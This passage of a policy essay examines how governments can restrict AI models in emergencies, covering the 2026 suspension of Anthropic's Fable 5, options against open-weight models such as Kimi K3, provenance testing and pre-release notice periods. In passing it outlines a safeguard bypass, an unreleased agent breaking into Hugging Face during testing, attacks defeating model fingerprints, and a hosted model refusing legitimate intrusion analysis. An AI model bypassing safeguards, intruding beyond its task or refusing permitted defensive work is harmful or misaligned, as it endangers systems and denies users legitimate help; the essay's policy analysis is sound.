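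Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already known. It also said that no tester had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills.

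Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company then tried the task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. It also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, counts more than 100 cybersecurity researchers who publicly objected to the ban.

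If the tests are right, the order did nothing to contain the ability described in Amazon's report. One of the eight models was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, which usually publishes its weights. Under the timing test, the catch-up time for that ability had already run out.

The government could still have had reason to worry. A narrow bypass is evidence about the safeguards as a whole, and those safeguards restricted access to skills that no open-weight model yet had. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal bypass. On the first evening, an official might not have known whether Amazon had found a harmless gap or the start of a much larger one. That uncertainty could justify a pause of a few days, but it is a poor reason for a longer restriction once testers have had time to investigate.

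Anthropic's statement supported a power to block models, provided that it came from a statute and that the process was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a fault must be to justify a block and how the government must show that the fault exists.

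### How the order went wrong

The order restricted access by nationality, which had little to do with the danger. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the American criminal would have kept access and a hospital in Canada would have lost it. It could not, so the order also cut off Americans from a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that officials targeted foreigners only because export control was the one legal tool immediately available.

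The restriction also covered Mythos 5, although the reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards. The organisations using Mythos 5 already had permission to use its hacking capabilities for defence, so they did not need to bypass safeguards, but they still lost access to the model for two weeks.

The ban on foreign employees could have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies at up to 70%. The order exempted naturalised citizens and permanent residents, so it affected fewer people than this figure suggests, but probably still a large number.

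Customers could also go elsewhere. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it and run it anywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the order. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the order could have affected only its timing and marketing. Still, customers who switched were moving to a model with much weaker controls on misuse. In a letter of 3 August, five senators raised a similar concern that unpredictable restrictions on American models encourage customers to adopt Chinese ones (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

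Lutnick's letter cited the law but did not explain the threat. This omission was especially damaging because the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful military use, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Some observers took the order as further punishment, and outsiders could not tell whether they were right without written reasons.

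The letter also set no condition for ending the restriction. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it. The closest thing to a condition was a post on X in which Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and the government would then lift the control.

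Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But according to Baran's account of the withdrawal letter, Lutnick also relied on promises about other matters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if it didn't. These may all be good commitments, but they also show how an order without an exit test can become a means of bargaining, since the company can't show that it has met a set condition for lifting the controls.

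### What a shutdown cannot recall

The June order worked because Anthropic could switch off the running copies. If someone had stolen the weights beforehand, the shutdown would not have affected the stolen copy, and the authority would have been in the same position as with an open-weight model. The episode did not test how an authority would find such a copy or stop its use.

The order also came after three days of public access. Users kept whatever they had already obtained, such as a list of flaws, working code or a large collection of answers for training another model. Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study bypasses, so it could have reviewed all three days. Such records can help Anthropic identify a misuser and warn a victim, but it can't take back an answer. The speed of the order therefore matters even for a hosted model, because users obtain more answers each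 day the model is available.

### Writing an order for a hosted model

A clause for hosted models should state that it covers remote access, whatever the user's nationality. This would avoid the argument over exports and let the authority target the dangerous capability. The clause should also offer several levels of restriction. The mildest is to block one type of request. Anthropic's new classifier does this by passing blocked requests to an older model, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often. A stricter order could limit the model to vetted users, as Lutnick did on 26 June, and the strictest would suspend it.

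Before choosing a level of restriction, the authority should ask the developer which restrictions it can apply that day. If an order depends on a check the developer can't perform, the result is a total shutdown, as happened here. The order should also name the other companies authorised to host the model, require everyone to keep their usage records, and exempt the staff and testers working on the repair.

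The authority should then compare the model with others available. The House members asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one developer and whether unrestricted models shared it. If several other models can do the same thing, an order against one of them shifts users to the others and doesn't contain the capability.

Giving reasons for the order is harder, because a full public explanation of a bypass would teach people to use it. The authority can give the developer the technical evidence in confidence, on the same day as the order, and publish a summary that leaves out the method. The developer should have a few days to reply while the restriction applies. Anthropic has proposed four measures for judging a bypass: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. An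 authority could adopt similar measures, but its own testers should do the scoring.

A developer must be able to pass the test for lifting the restriction. Anthropic doubts that any company can make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so requiring that would amount to a permanent ban. A workable test might require that the reported technique fail in at least 99% of attempts by government testers, and that the testers find no variant that gives users more capability than other available models do. The order should name the official who decides and set a deadline for the decision, counted from the developer's request for a retest.

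An end date protects the developer from an order that stays in force because officials have lost interest or want to keep their leverage. The June episode lasted 18 days, so a 30-day order would have covered it. The authority could renew the order if it published fresh findings, up to a limit based on catch-up time. Three 30-day renewals would have extended the June order to 10 October, 13 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

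Short orders tend to expire before a judge can rule, as the Legion LegalTech case illustrates. A clause can deal with this problem by giving the developer and its customers a quick independent review, perhaps within ten days, and by letting a court decide whether the order was lawful even after it has expired.

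## Restricting a model whose weights are public

After Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, no single company could switch the model off, so the US government lost the option it had used against Anthropic in June. Moonshot had controlled access between the announcement on 16 July and the release of the weights, but from Beijing, where an American order has no force.

### What Washington considered for Kimi K3

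Four days after the announcement, Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that the administration was returning to an old plan, and that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes milder measures that officials had explored, such as limiting government purchasing and issuing cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models.

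Other proposals went further. Lawfare reports that officials weighed an executive order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and weighed putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also lists a national emergency declaration restricting commercial dealings in the models. It mentions the idea of using export controls against imports too, which it calls "puzzling".

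Much of the argument was about how Moonshot had made the model. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Even if both accusations are true, they are a poor basis for an emergency listing, because whether a model is dangerous doesn't depend on whether the company got its chips legally.

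The industry objected quickly. In an open letter, 179 AI companies asked the government to keep foreign open models available to American developers, with "proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined later. Many signatories had money at stake because they sell chips or computing power to people who run open models, or build products on them. Still, their main practical point is hard to answer. As *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues, a US ban would take the model away from American researchers but leave it available to everyone else, including attackers.

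Restricting a public model would also take it away from defenders. In July an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face asked a hosted American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as hacking. The company then did the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers.

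Anthropic did not sign the letter. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by Chinese companies, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Just Security rejects the measures against distillation and builds on the proposal for safety tests. It would require any model, foreign or domestic, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before companies could offer it on the US market, and would let the authority withdraw the model if later tests found a flaw. China already screens models before developers may offer them to the public there. Such a withdrawal is close to an emergency listing, but it would not delete copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

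The government did much less than officials had floated. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October there had been no new Entity List action over distillation and no broad ban on commercial use. Diplomacy seems to explain part of this. In June, before Kimi K3 was public, a panel of government departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

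American open-weight models did not come under closer control either. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government's new voluntary safety review exempted them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* concedes that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt open models from efforts to reduce their risks.

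The restrictions that advanced concerned the government's own use of Chinese models. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's China committee were still recommending ways to find out which models American companies were running. Four months after the weights came out, the federal government had not stopped ordinary American businesses from downloading Kimi K3.

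### Why export rules left published weights out

US export rules already had a category for AI weights when Kimi K3 appeared, but it excluded models like this one. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091 on the export control list, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the rule's broad exclusion for any model whose weights were public.

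The exclusion follows an old principle that export rules generally do not cover information anyone can obtain without restriction. A licence requirement is useful when an exporter has something the foreign buyer lacks, but after publication the buyer can get it without the exporter. BIS also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish weights were greater than the risks. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because foreigners could already download a stronger model.

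Regulators also have good constitutional reason to avoid licensing publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get an export licence to publish encryption code, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

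In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The bureau formally withdrew it eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). So in July 2026 the only list entry written for AI weights was one the government had said it would not enforce. Even if enforced, the entry would not have covered Kimi K3 after 27 July.

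Congress or BIS could change the exclusion, as Commerce did for guns. Since 2020, its rules have controlled some firearm files even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a machine that makes a gun's main parts. Weights are similar in that a computer can use them directly. But such a rule binds whoever posts the file from the United States, and it would not have restricted what a company in Beijing could publish.

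The other legal routes also have gaps. The emergency economic powers act exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block a TikTok ban issued under the act. Model weights may or may not qualify for it. Just Security suggests that a company whose model had been copied could ask the International Trade Commission to keep the infringing product out of the country. The commission can block physical goods, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held, in a case about digital models of teeth, that it has no power over data sent electronically. An emergency clause for open weights would therefore need its own statute that says whom it binds.

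### Sites and companies that supply the model

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints (much the same as control points). Several chokepoints remain after publication, and how useful they are depends on who has to pass through them.

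Download sites are the most obvious target for an order. Hugging Face is an American company, and an order could make it delete Kimi K3 within hours, along with the derivatives whose pages name it as their parent. This would stop downloads by people who follow a link from a tutorial and by companies whose software fetches models automatically from the site. Everyone who already had the file would keep it, and new users could get it from ModelScope, a repository Alibaba runs in China, or from a file-sharing network, where users pass pieces of a file to each other and no central site has to store it. Meta's first LLaMA model spread through file sharing in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers.

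Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of three language models, on 15 April 2024 and took it down within about a day. They explained that they had accidentally missed a toxicity test that the company required before release. Before the takedown, other people had copied two of the models, including the largest, and they put the copies back on Hugging Face. Commercial hosts sold access to them.

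The WizardLM-2 case is good evidence of how public weights get copied, but weaker evidence of what a legal order to remove them would achieve. Microsoft had released the models under a licence that let anyone redistribute them, and no authority told Hugging Face to remove the copies. Hugging Face would probably have complied with a legal order. But after a day, the files could no longer be recovered from private disks, even though Microsoft itself wanted to withdraw the model.

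Few people own hardware that can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so restricting the companies that run it for others would work better than restricting the sites that store it. Seven companies were selling access on the day of release. An order making American hosts liable would have cut off most of their customers at once, and could have required the hosts to keep records of past use.

Foreign hosts would have remained available, including Moonshot itself, which sells access over the internet. An order against hosts also does not reach customers who rent a machine from a cloud company and load the weights privately. The cloud company does not normally inspect its customers' files, and customers can encrypt them. Smaller models such as GLM-5.3 are even harder to control through hosts because more organisations can run them themselves.

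Calling this an export control would reopen the dispute over whether remote access is an export. Another essay in Just Security points out that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. A domestic duty on hosts would cover both American and foreign customers, regardless of what counts as an export.

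The Entity List is even less direct, since it doesn't prohibit anyone from downloading what a listed company gives away. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3. Khawam's thesis is therefore more convincing when applied to what a developer needs to build its next model, or to companies that want to keep trading with the United States, than to a file that is already public.

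### App stores, public purchasers and business users

Restricting access through app stores affects the most casual users with the fewest orders, because Apple and Google control how most people install software on a phone. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, and by the next day the DeepSeek app had disappeared from both stores in Italy. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation.

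An emergency listing could hardly be faster than this. But the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model stayed on Hugging Face, where Italians could still download them. That was compatible with the order's purpose of protecting privacy, because a person who runs R1 on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek. An order meant to restrict a dangerous capability would have failed if the weights had stayed available, because they contain the capability.

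South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. An app store order also does not cover websites, or other companies' apps that use the same model without disclosing it. It is best treated as a way to reduce casual use, and most casual users were not planning an attack.

A government can restrict its own purchases without searching for anyone. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products immediately and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order also covers third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology, and that agencies can ask for exceptions. The order does not apply to national security systems.

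The public learned of the order only in October. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, linked it to a new DeepSeek model released a couple of days earlier, but the order was already almost three months old. The delay probably did little harm, because the agencies bound by the order did not need to read about it in the Federal Register, but a three-month delay would be unreasonable for an order that binds the general public.

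The order targeted a company other than the one that makes Kimi K3. Two bills would cover more companies. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, and would ban their models and derivatives from the Defense Department. Neither was law when Zhou described them. Listing developers by name is easy to administer, but it restricts their harmless models and does not cover dangerous models from other developers.

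Purchasing rules can change behaviour outside government. An American software company that wants federal contracts may drop a restricted model from all its products, since keeping two versions is expensive. Zhou expects a chilling effect of this kind. It could be quite large, and the authority wouldn't have to inspect anyone to achieve it.

Business users without government contracts are harder to reach. The House committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. After seven months, they concluded that much of the American economy's use of Chinese models was hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. The last buyer may not know that the product contains the model. The House Committee on Homeland Security compares this with Huawei's network equipment,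 which Congress spent $5 billion to replace, but notes that equipment is easier to find.

Most large companies would obey an order if they knew it applied to them, because they have lawyers and auditors, and an employee may report a breach. An emergency order should therefore require software sellers to tell their customers which model the software runs on. It should also give companies a realistic time to switch, as replacing a model deep inside a product can take months. In the meantime, it should impose an interim restriction, such as switching off the function that worries the authority. A small firm running the model on its own machine might never hear about the order.

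### Bans on supplying or possessing the weights

A criminal law could apply to everyone, including people who never use Hugging Face or a cloud provider. It could ban supply, which means passing the weights on, or possession, which means keeping a copy.

In May 2013 the US government used a measure much like an emergency listing to try to stop the supply of a dangerous file. Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, had published designs for the Liberator, a pistol that people could make almost entirely on a 3D printer. On 8 May the State Department sent the group a letter telling it to take these and some other gun files offline until the department had decided whether arms export rules covered them.

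The group complied at once. By its own count, people had already downloaded the pistol's files more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. The department then took about two years to decide that its rules covered the pistol. During that time, the order prevented Defense Distributed from publishing the files, though many others already had them.

Even so, anyone with the file had to print the parts, add a metal firing pin and find ammunition, so police kept some of the control points they have for ordinary weapons. A cyberattack model needs no such parts, so police would not have those control points.

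A ban on supply would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights as such, but that restricting an open release would still be a "prior restraint", censorship before publication that courts view with great suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds the status of weights unclear but recommends free-speech protections in any licensing system. Such protections seem sensible for an emergency clause, which will have to survive its first court case during the emergency. A prompt hearing before a judge and a narrow definition of the banned file would help.

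Possession is harder to police than supply. Somebody who offers a file to strangers has to make it findable, so investigators can find it too. But police would usually discover a copy kept offline only after seizing the computer for some other reason. A ban on possession would therefore do little to help them find someone preparing an attack, though it could give prosecutors a useful extra charge if that person was caught and they couldn't prove the plan.

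The strongest argument against banning possession is the number of innocent people who already hold the model. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. Congress did not pass the bill, but commentators pointed out that under it, downloading DeepSeek's model could have carried up to 20 years in prison. If a temporary order criminalizes every student who downloaded a popular model last month, few prosecutors will enforce it and many researchers will hide their copies. An emergency clause would work better if it banned supply first and punished possession only when the holder intended to cause harm.

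### Recognising an altered model

These restrictions all depend on being able to tell whether a file is the listed model. The simplest method is a file fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always give the same code, and different files practically never do. A download site can automatically check each new upload against a list of banned codes, with almost no false alarms.

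A file's hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so a hash list stops only exact copies. Modified copies can get past the list even when nobody is trying to evade the order. The compressed version of Kimi K3 that appeared the day after release already had different hashes.

To find derivatives of a restricted model, an enforcer has to test whether other models descend from it. One group of tests compares the models' weights. Developers start training from random weights, and two models with different starting weights end up with statistically unrelated ones, even if they learn the same skills. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative's weights still closely resemble its parent's.

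Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. An evader could defeat a simple comparison by shuffling a model's internal units, which reorders the weights without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches the units by how they respond to inputs. This test also worked on models that a developer had partly cut down or retrained.

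In *AWM* (2025), Zeng, Chen and colleagues reported perfect results in distinguishing 60 pairs of related models from 90 unrelated pairs. The related models had been heavily changed, including by long further training and the removal of some weights. Each comparison took less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card, so computing needs would not be a serious obstacle for models of ordinary size.

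The tests raised no false alarms on 90 unrelated pairs, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an authority screening all of Hugging Face's 200,000 or so text-generation models would wrongly flag about 6,000. Even at 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 200. The tests may well be more accurate than that, but an authority would need far larger trials before it let a program delete people's models without a human check.

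Comparing weights also requires both files. If a company offers only a hosted service, the enforcer can instead send it prompts and compare its answers with those of the listed model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena did this for more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Their test measures whether two models agree more often than unrelated models normally do. It found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives.

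A behaviour test would miss 10% to 20% of derivatives. A larger share of its positive results would probably be false in real use than in the study, because a big repository contains few derivatives of any one listed model among many unrelated models. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 700 times as many. The test could work just as well at that size, but a criminal case should not rely on that assumption.

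Most of these results also come from models whose makers were not trying to hide. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) examines deliberate attempts to defeat the methods developers use to prove that a hosted model is theirs, such as checking how it answers certain secret questions. Attacks designed for each method completely defeated ten recent ones while keeping the models useful. These methods differ somewhat from tests for shared weights, which are harder to fool when the enforcer has the file. But an enforcer who can only ask the model questions has to rely on answers from the suspect's computer.

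Comparing weights does not identify distilled models. A distilled model starts from its own random weights and learns from the original model's answers, so the two sets of weights need not have anything in common. Section 1651 would nevertheless count distilled models as derivatives. An enforcer would have to prove the distillation from training records or from similar behaviour, but two models can behave alike because they learned from the same public text.

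Even a perfect test of whether one model descends from another would not show whether the descendant is dangerous. An order against Kimi K3 "and all derivatives" would have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, its further-trained successor, as soon as it was released, but it would also cover a version shrunk so far that it could barely write a program. A better clause would treat descent as a reason to restrict a file provisionally, then let its holder show through a capability test that the dangerous skill is gone. The holder should have to repeat the test after light fine-tuning, because a skill that a few hours of training can restore has not really been removed.

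### What a listing can still change

A listing can greatly change what law-abiding users do. If the main download sites removed Kimi K3, American hosts stopped serving it and app stores removed the apps, most casual users would move to another model the same day. Most large companies would follow, but more slowly. This helps when the harm grows with the number of users, for example if a model tends to give dangerous medical advice or writes insecure code that companies then install.

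Large criminal operations would also lose some convenience. An attacker who relied on a cheap American host would have to find a foreign one or get hardware, and both take money and leave traces. The effect shrinks over time as people compress the model and other developers publish better ones.

Someone who already has a model and intends to commit crimes with it is unlikely to delete it because it has been listed. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 with an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees estimate that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. After that, the holder needs nothing more from the developer, the download site or any other company that received the order.

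This makes the exemptions in an order unusually important. A strict listing could leave defenders worse equipped than before, because hospitals, banks and security researchers would give up their copies while attackers kept theirs. The Hugging Face incident is an example of what defenders might lose. An order should let vetted defenders keep and run the model without waiting for a licence, and let testers keep the altered versions they need to recognise new ones.

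An authority should also decide beforehand what would count as success. Downloads from Hugging Face will fall to zero after an order, but this hardly measures what attackers are doing. Better measures are how many hosts still sell access, what they charge, and how often investigators find the model in real attacks. If investigators don't find it less often within a few months, the listing mostly burdens people who were never the danger, and the authority should let it expire and work on repairing the systems that the model can attack.

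## Requiring notice before release

An authority that first hears of an open-weight model on release day has no useful emergency power, because the weights spread within hours. Even an order written in advance and issued within minutes would not reach people downloading the file in other countries. The authority can find out earlier by requiring notice before release.

A *notice period* is the time between telling an authority about a planned release and making it. With notice, the timing test for an open-weight model becomes:

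testing time + decision time + compliance time < notice period

Compliance takes almost no time here, because the developer only has to refrain from uploading a file. The notice period therefore has to be long enough for testing and a decision. Notice alone doesn't stop a release, so the authority also needs the power to hold the model back if it finds the test results unacceptable. Even without that power, it could use the time to warn the makers of vulnerable software and prepare orders to hosting companies.

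### What triggers the duty to notify

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, gives the earliest warning because developers have to plan a large training run before it starts. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

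6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The threshold in the abandoned US AI Diffusion Rule was ten times higher. One of the most influential open models of early 2025 used about a third as many operations as the EU threshold, so it would have triggered neither rule.

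Lowering the threshold would catch more such models, along with many harmless ones. It would still miss a small model that gained its skills by distillation, or a derivative that needed little extra training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less.

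Test results are closer to what the authority cares about. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just under the threshold, but it also prevents them from checking their own models. They have to ask the government, which the order allows during development. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at it but good at helping people make biological weapons could pass unnoticed.

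Test results also come late. A half-trained model may lack skills that the finished one has, and by the time the model is finished, the company may have promised customers a release date.

A developer may also learn about a danger before any official test does, for example when its staff see the model break into a system during ordinary work. A duty to report such findings imposes little burden, but it gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. The clause can weaken that incentive by requiring every developer above a modest compute threshold to run set tests at fixed points in training and keep the results.

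These triggers work best together. Planned compute could trigger a short registration, giving the model's expected size and release month. Full notice would follow when a test or finding crossed the danger line, or when the developer decided to publish the weights of a registered model. The decision to publish deserves its own trigger because the developer can't take back published weights.

### What the developer hands over

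The notice must give a release date, and the clause must define "release". Some of the companies that sold access to Kimi K3 on its first day probably had the files beforehand. If the notice period ran until the public release date, copies could leave the developer's control while the authority was still testing. The US order avoids this by placing the government's access before release to "other trusted partners". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public release usually comes after the partner phase, so ordinary customers can wait longer than 30 days. For open weights, the period should end before the developer first gives the files to anyone outside its control.

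Testers need more than a chat window to assess an open-weight model. They have to be able to fine-tune it, as some downloaders will, to see what it can do without its refusals and after extra training.

Giving the government the weights makes testing easy but creates another copy that could be stolen. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the review framework that the White House showed companies in August requires high-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses the models. Testing on the developer's computers would avoid the extra copy, but the developer might then see classified test questions.

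Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the test results more accurate but leaves less time for repairs. A clause could partly achieve both accuracy and repair time by requiring early registration and starting the testing period only when the near-final model arrives. The developer should then give the authority a hash of the tested file, so that anyone can check whether the published file is the same. If the developer changes the weights after the tests, it should have to resubmit them for at least a short retest.

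The rest of the notice contains routine but useful information: the training compute, the developer's own test results, any model that the new one is derived from, and a list of everyone who already has a copy.

### The length of the period, and what silence means

The US order allows up to 30 days. The law firm Pillsbury notes earlier reports that drafts would have allowed as many as 90. British and American testers produced a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills within a week of public access, while the UK AI Security Institute took 46 days to publish its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month is therefore probably enough for a useful first assessment of cyberattack risk, but not for a thorough study of every danger.

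A longer notice period also does more harm to the developer's business. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on cyber skills by four to seven months. If the lag is four months, a 30-day wait would lengthen it by a quarter and a 90-day wait by three quarters. Defenders would welcome the extra time, but an open-weight developer could lose much of its market to rivals that didn't have to wait.

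Drafters also have to decide what happens if the notice period ends before the authority replies. Existing safety laws differ on this. A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States can start 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency imposes a hold. Until 2016, a similar rule with a 90-day period applied to new industrial chemicals. Congress then required the Environmental Protection Agency to make a finding on each chemical before production could begin, and reviews have often taken longer than 90 days.

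Treating silence as permission stops an overworked or hostile agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But an AI authority can't take back published weights the way the drug agency can halt a trial it should never have allowed. A reasonable compromise would let most models go ahead after 30 days of silence. The authority could extend the period once, in writing, if it named the test the model had failed or that testers hadn't finished. Models above a high danger threshold would need an explicit answer, and the developer could ask a court to order one if the authority was late.

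### A 30-day timetable

Suppose the authority spends 2 days on intake, 14 on testing, 7 on outside review and 7 on the decision. During intake, staff check that the file is complete and that they can run the model. In the outside review, experts who didn't run the tests look for mistakes, and the developer can reply during the decision week. The table shows what happens if the model fails a test on the last day of testing and the developer needs a week to repair it.

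| Step | No failure | Failure, then a full retest | Failure, then a 4-day retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | Days 1–2 | Days 1–2 | Days 1–2 |
| Testing | Days 3–16 | Days 3–16 | Days 3–16 |
| Repair | – | Days 17–23 | Days 17–23 |
| Retest | – | Days 24–37 | Days 24–27 |
| Outside review | Days 17–23 | Days 38–44 | Days 28–34 |
| Decision | Days 24–30 | Days 45–51 | Days 35–41 |

The schedule has no spare days, so one failure adds 11 to 21 days. If the law doesn't allow an extension, the authority has to choose on day 30 between allowing the release of a model that failed and refusing one that the developer might have fixed.

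Running the most worrying tests first would help. If the model failed on day 6, a week's repair would end on day 13 and leave three days for a retest before the outside review. However, the repair would change the model's weights, so the testers would also need to repeat some of the tests it had already passed.

A week may be too short to repair an open-weight model. More refusal training would not count as a repair, because users can remove it. The developer would have to remove the skill itself, which is hard, as Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests.

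Kimi K3's weights were released on 27 July, eleven days after the model was announced. If the authority had received notice at the announcement, it would have finished intake and nine of the 14 days of testing by the release. It would have needed notice by 27 June, 19 days before the announcement, to complete a review with no failures, and by 6 June to allow for one failure and a full retest.

### The American review

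The US review is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. An essay in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed such a requirement by executive order without relying on a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. A compulsory notice rule would therefore need an act of Congress, or a much better argument from existing law than the order offers.

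*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, finds no penalty for staying out but warns that a company might be worse placed to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) goes further and calls the arrangement a de facto compulsory licensing system. It cites as evidence the government's action against Fable 5 and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, both in June. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that, after pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations.

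These cases are fairly good evidence that a voluntary review can bind a company in practice. But both companies sold access to hosted models, and the government has much less leverage over a developer that has already published its weights.

The August framework left out open models. Axios reports that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither of the last two terms clearly. The framework also specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the same briefings that they might add open models later.

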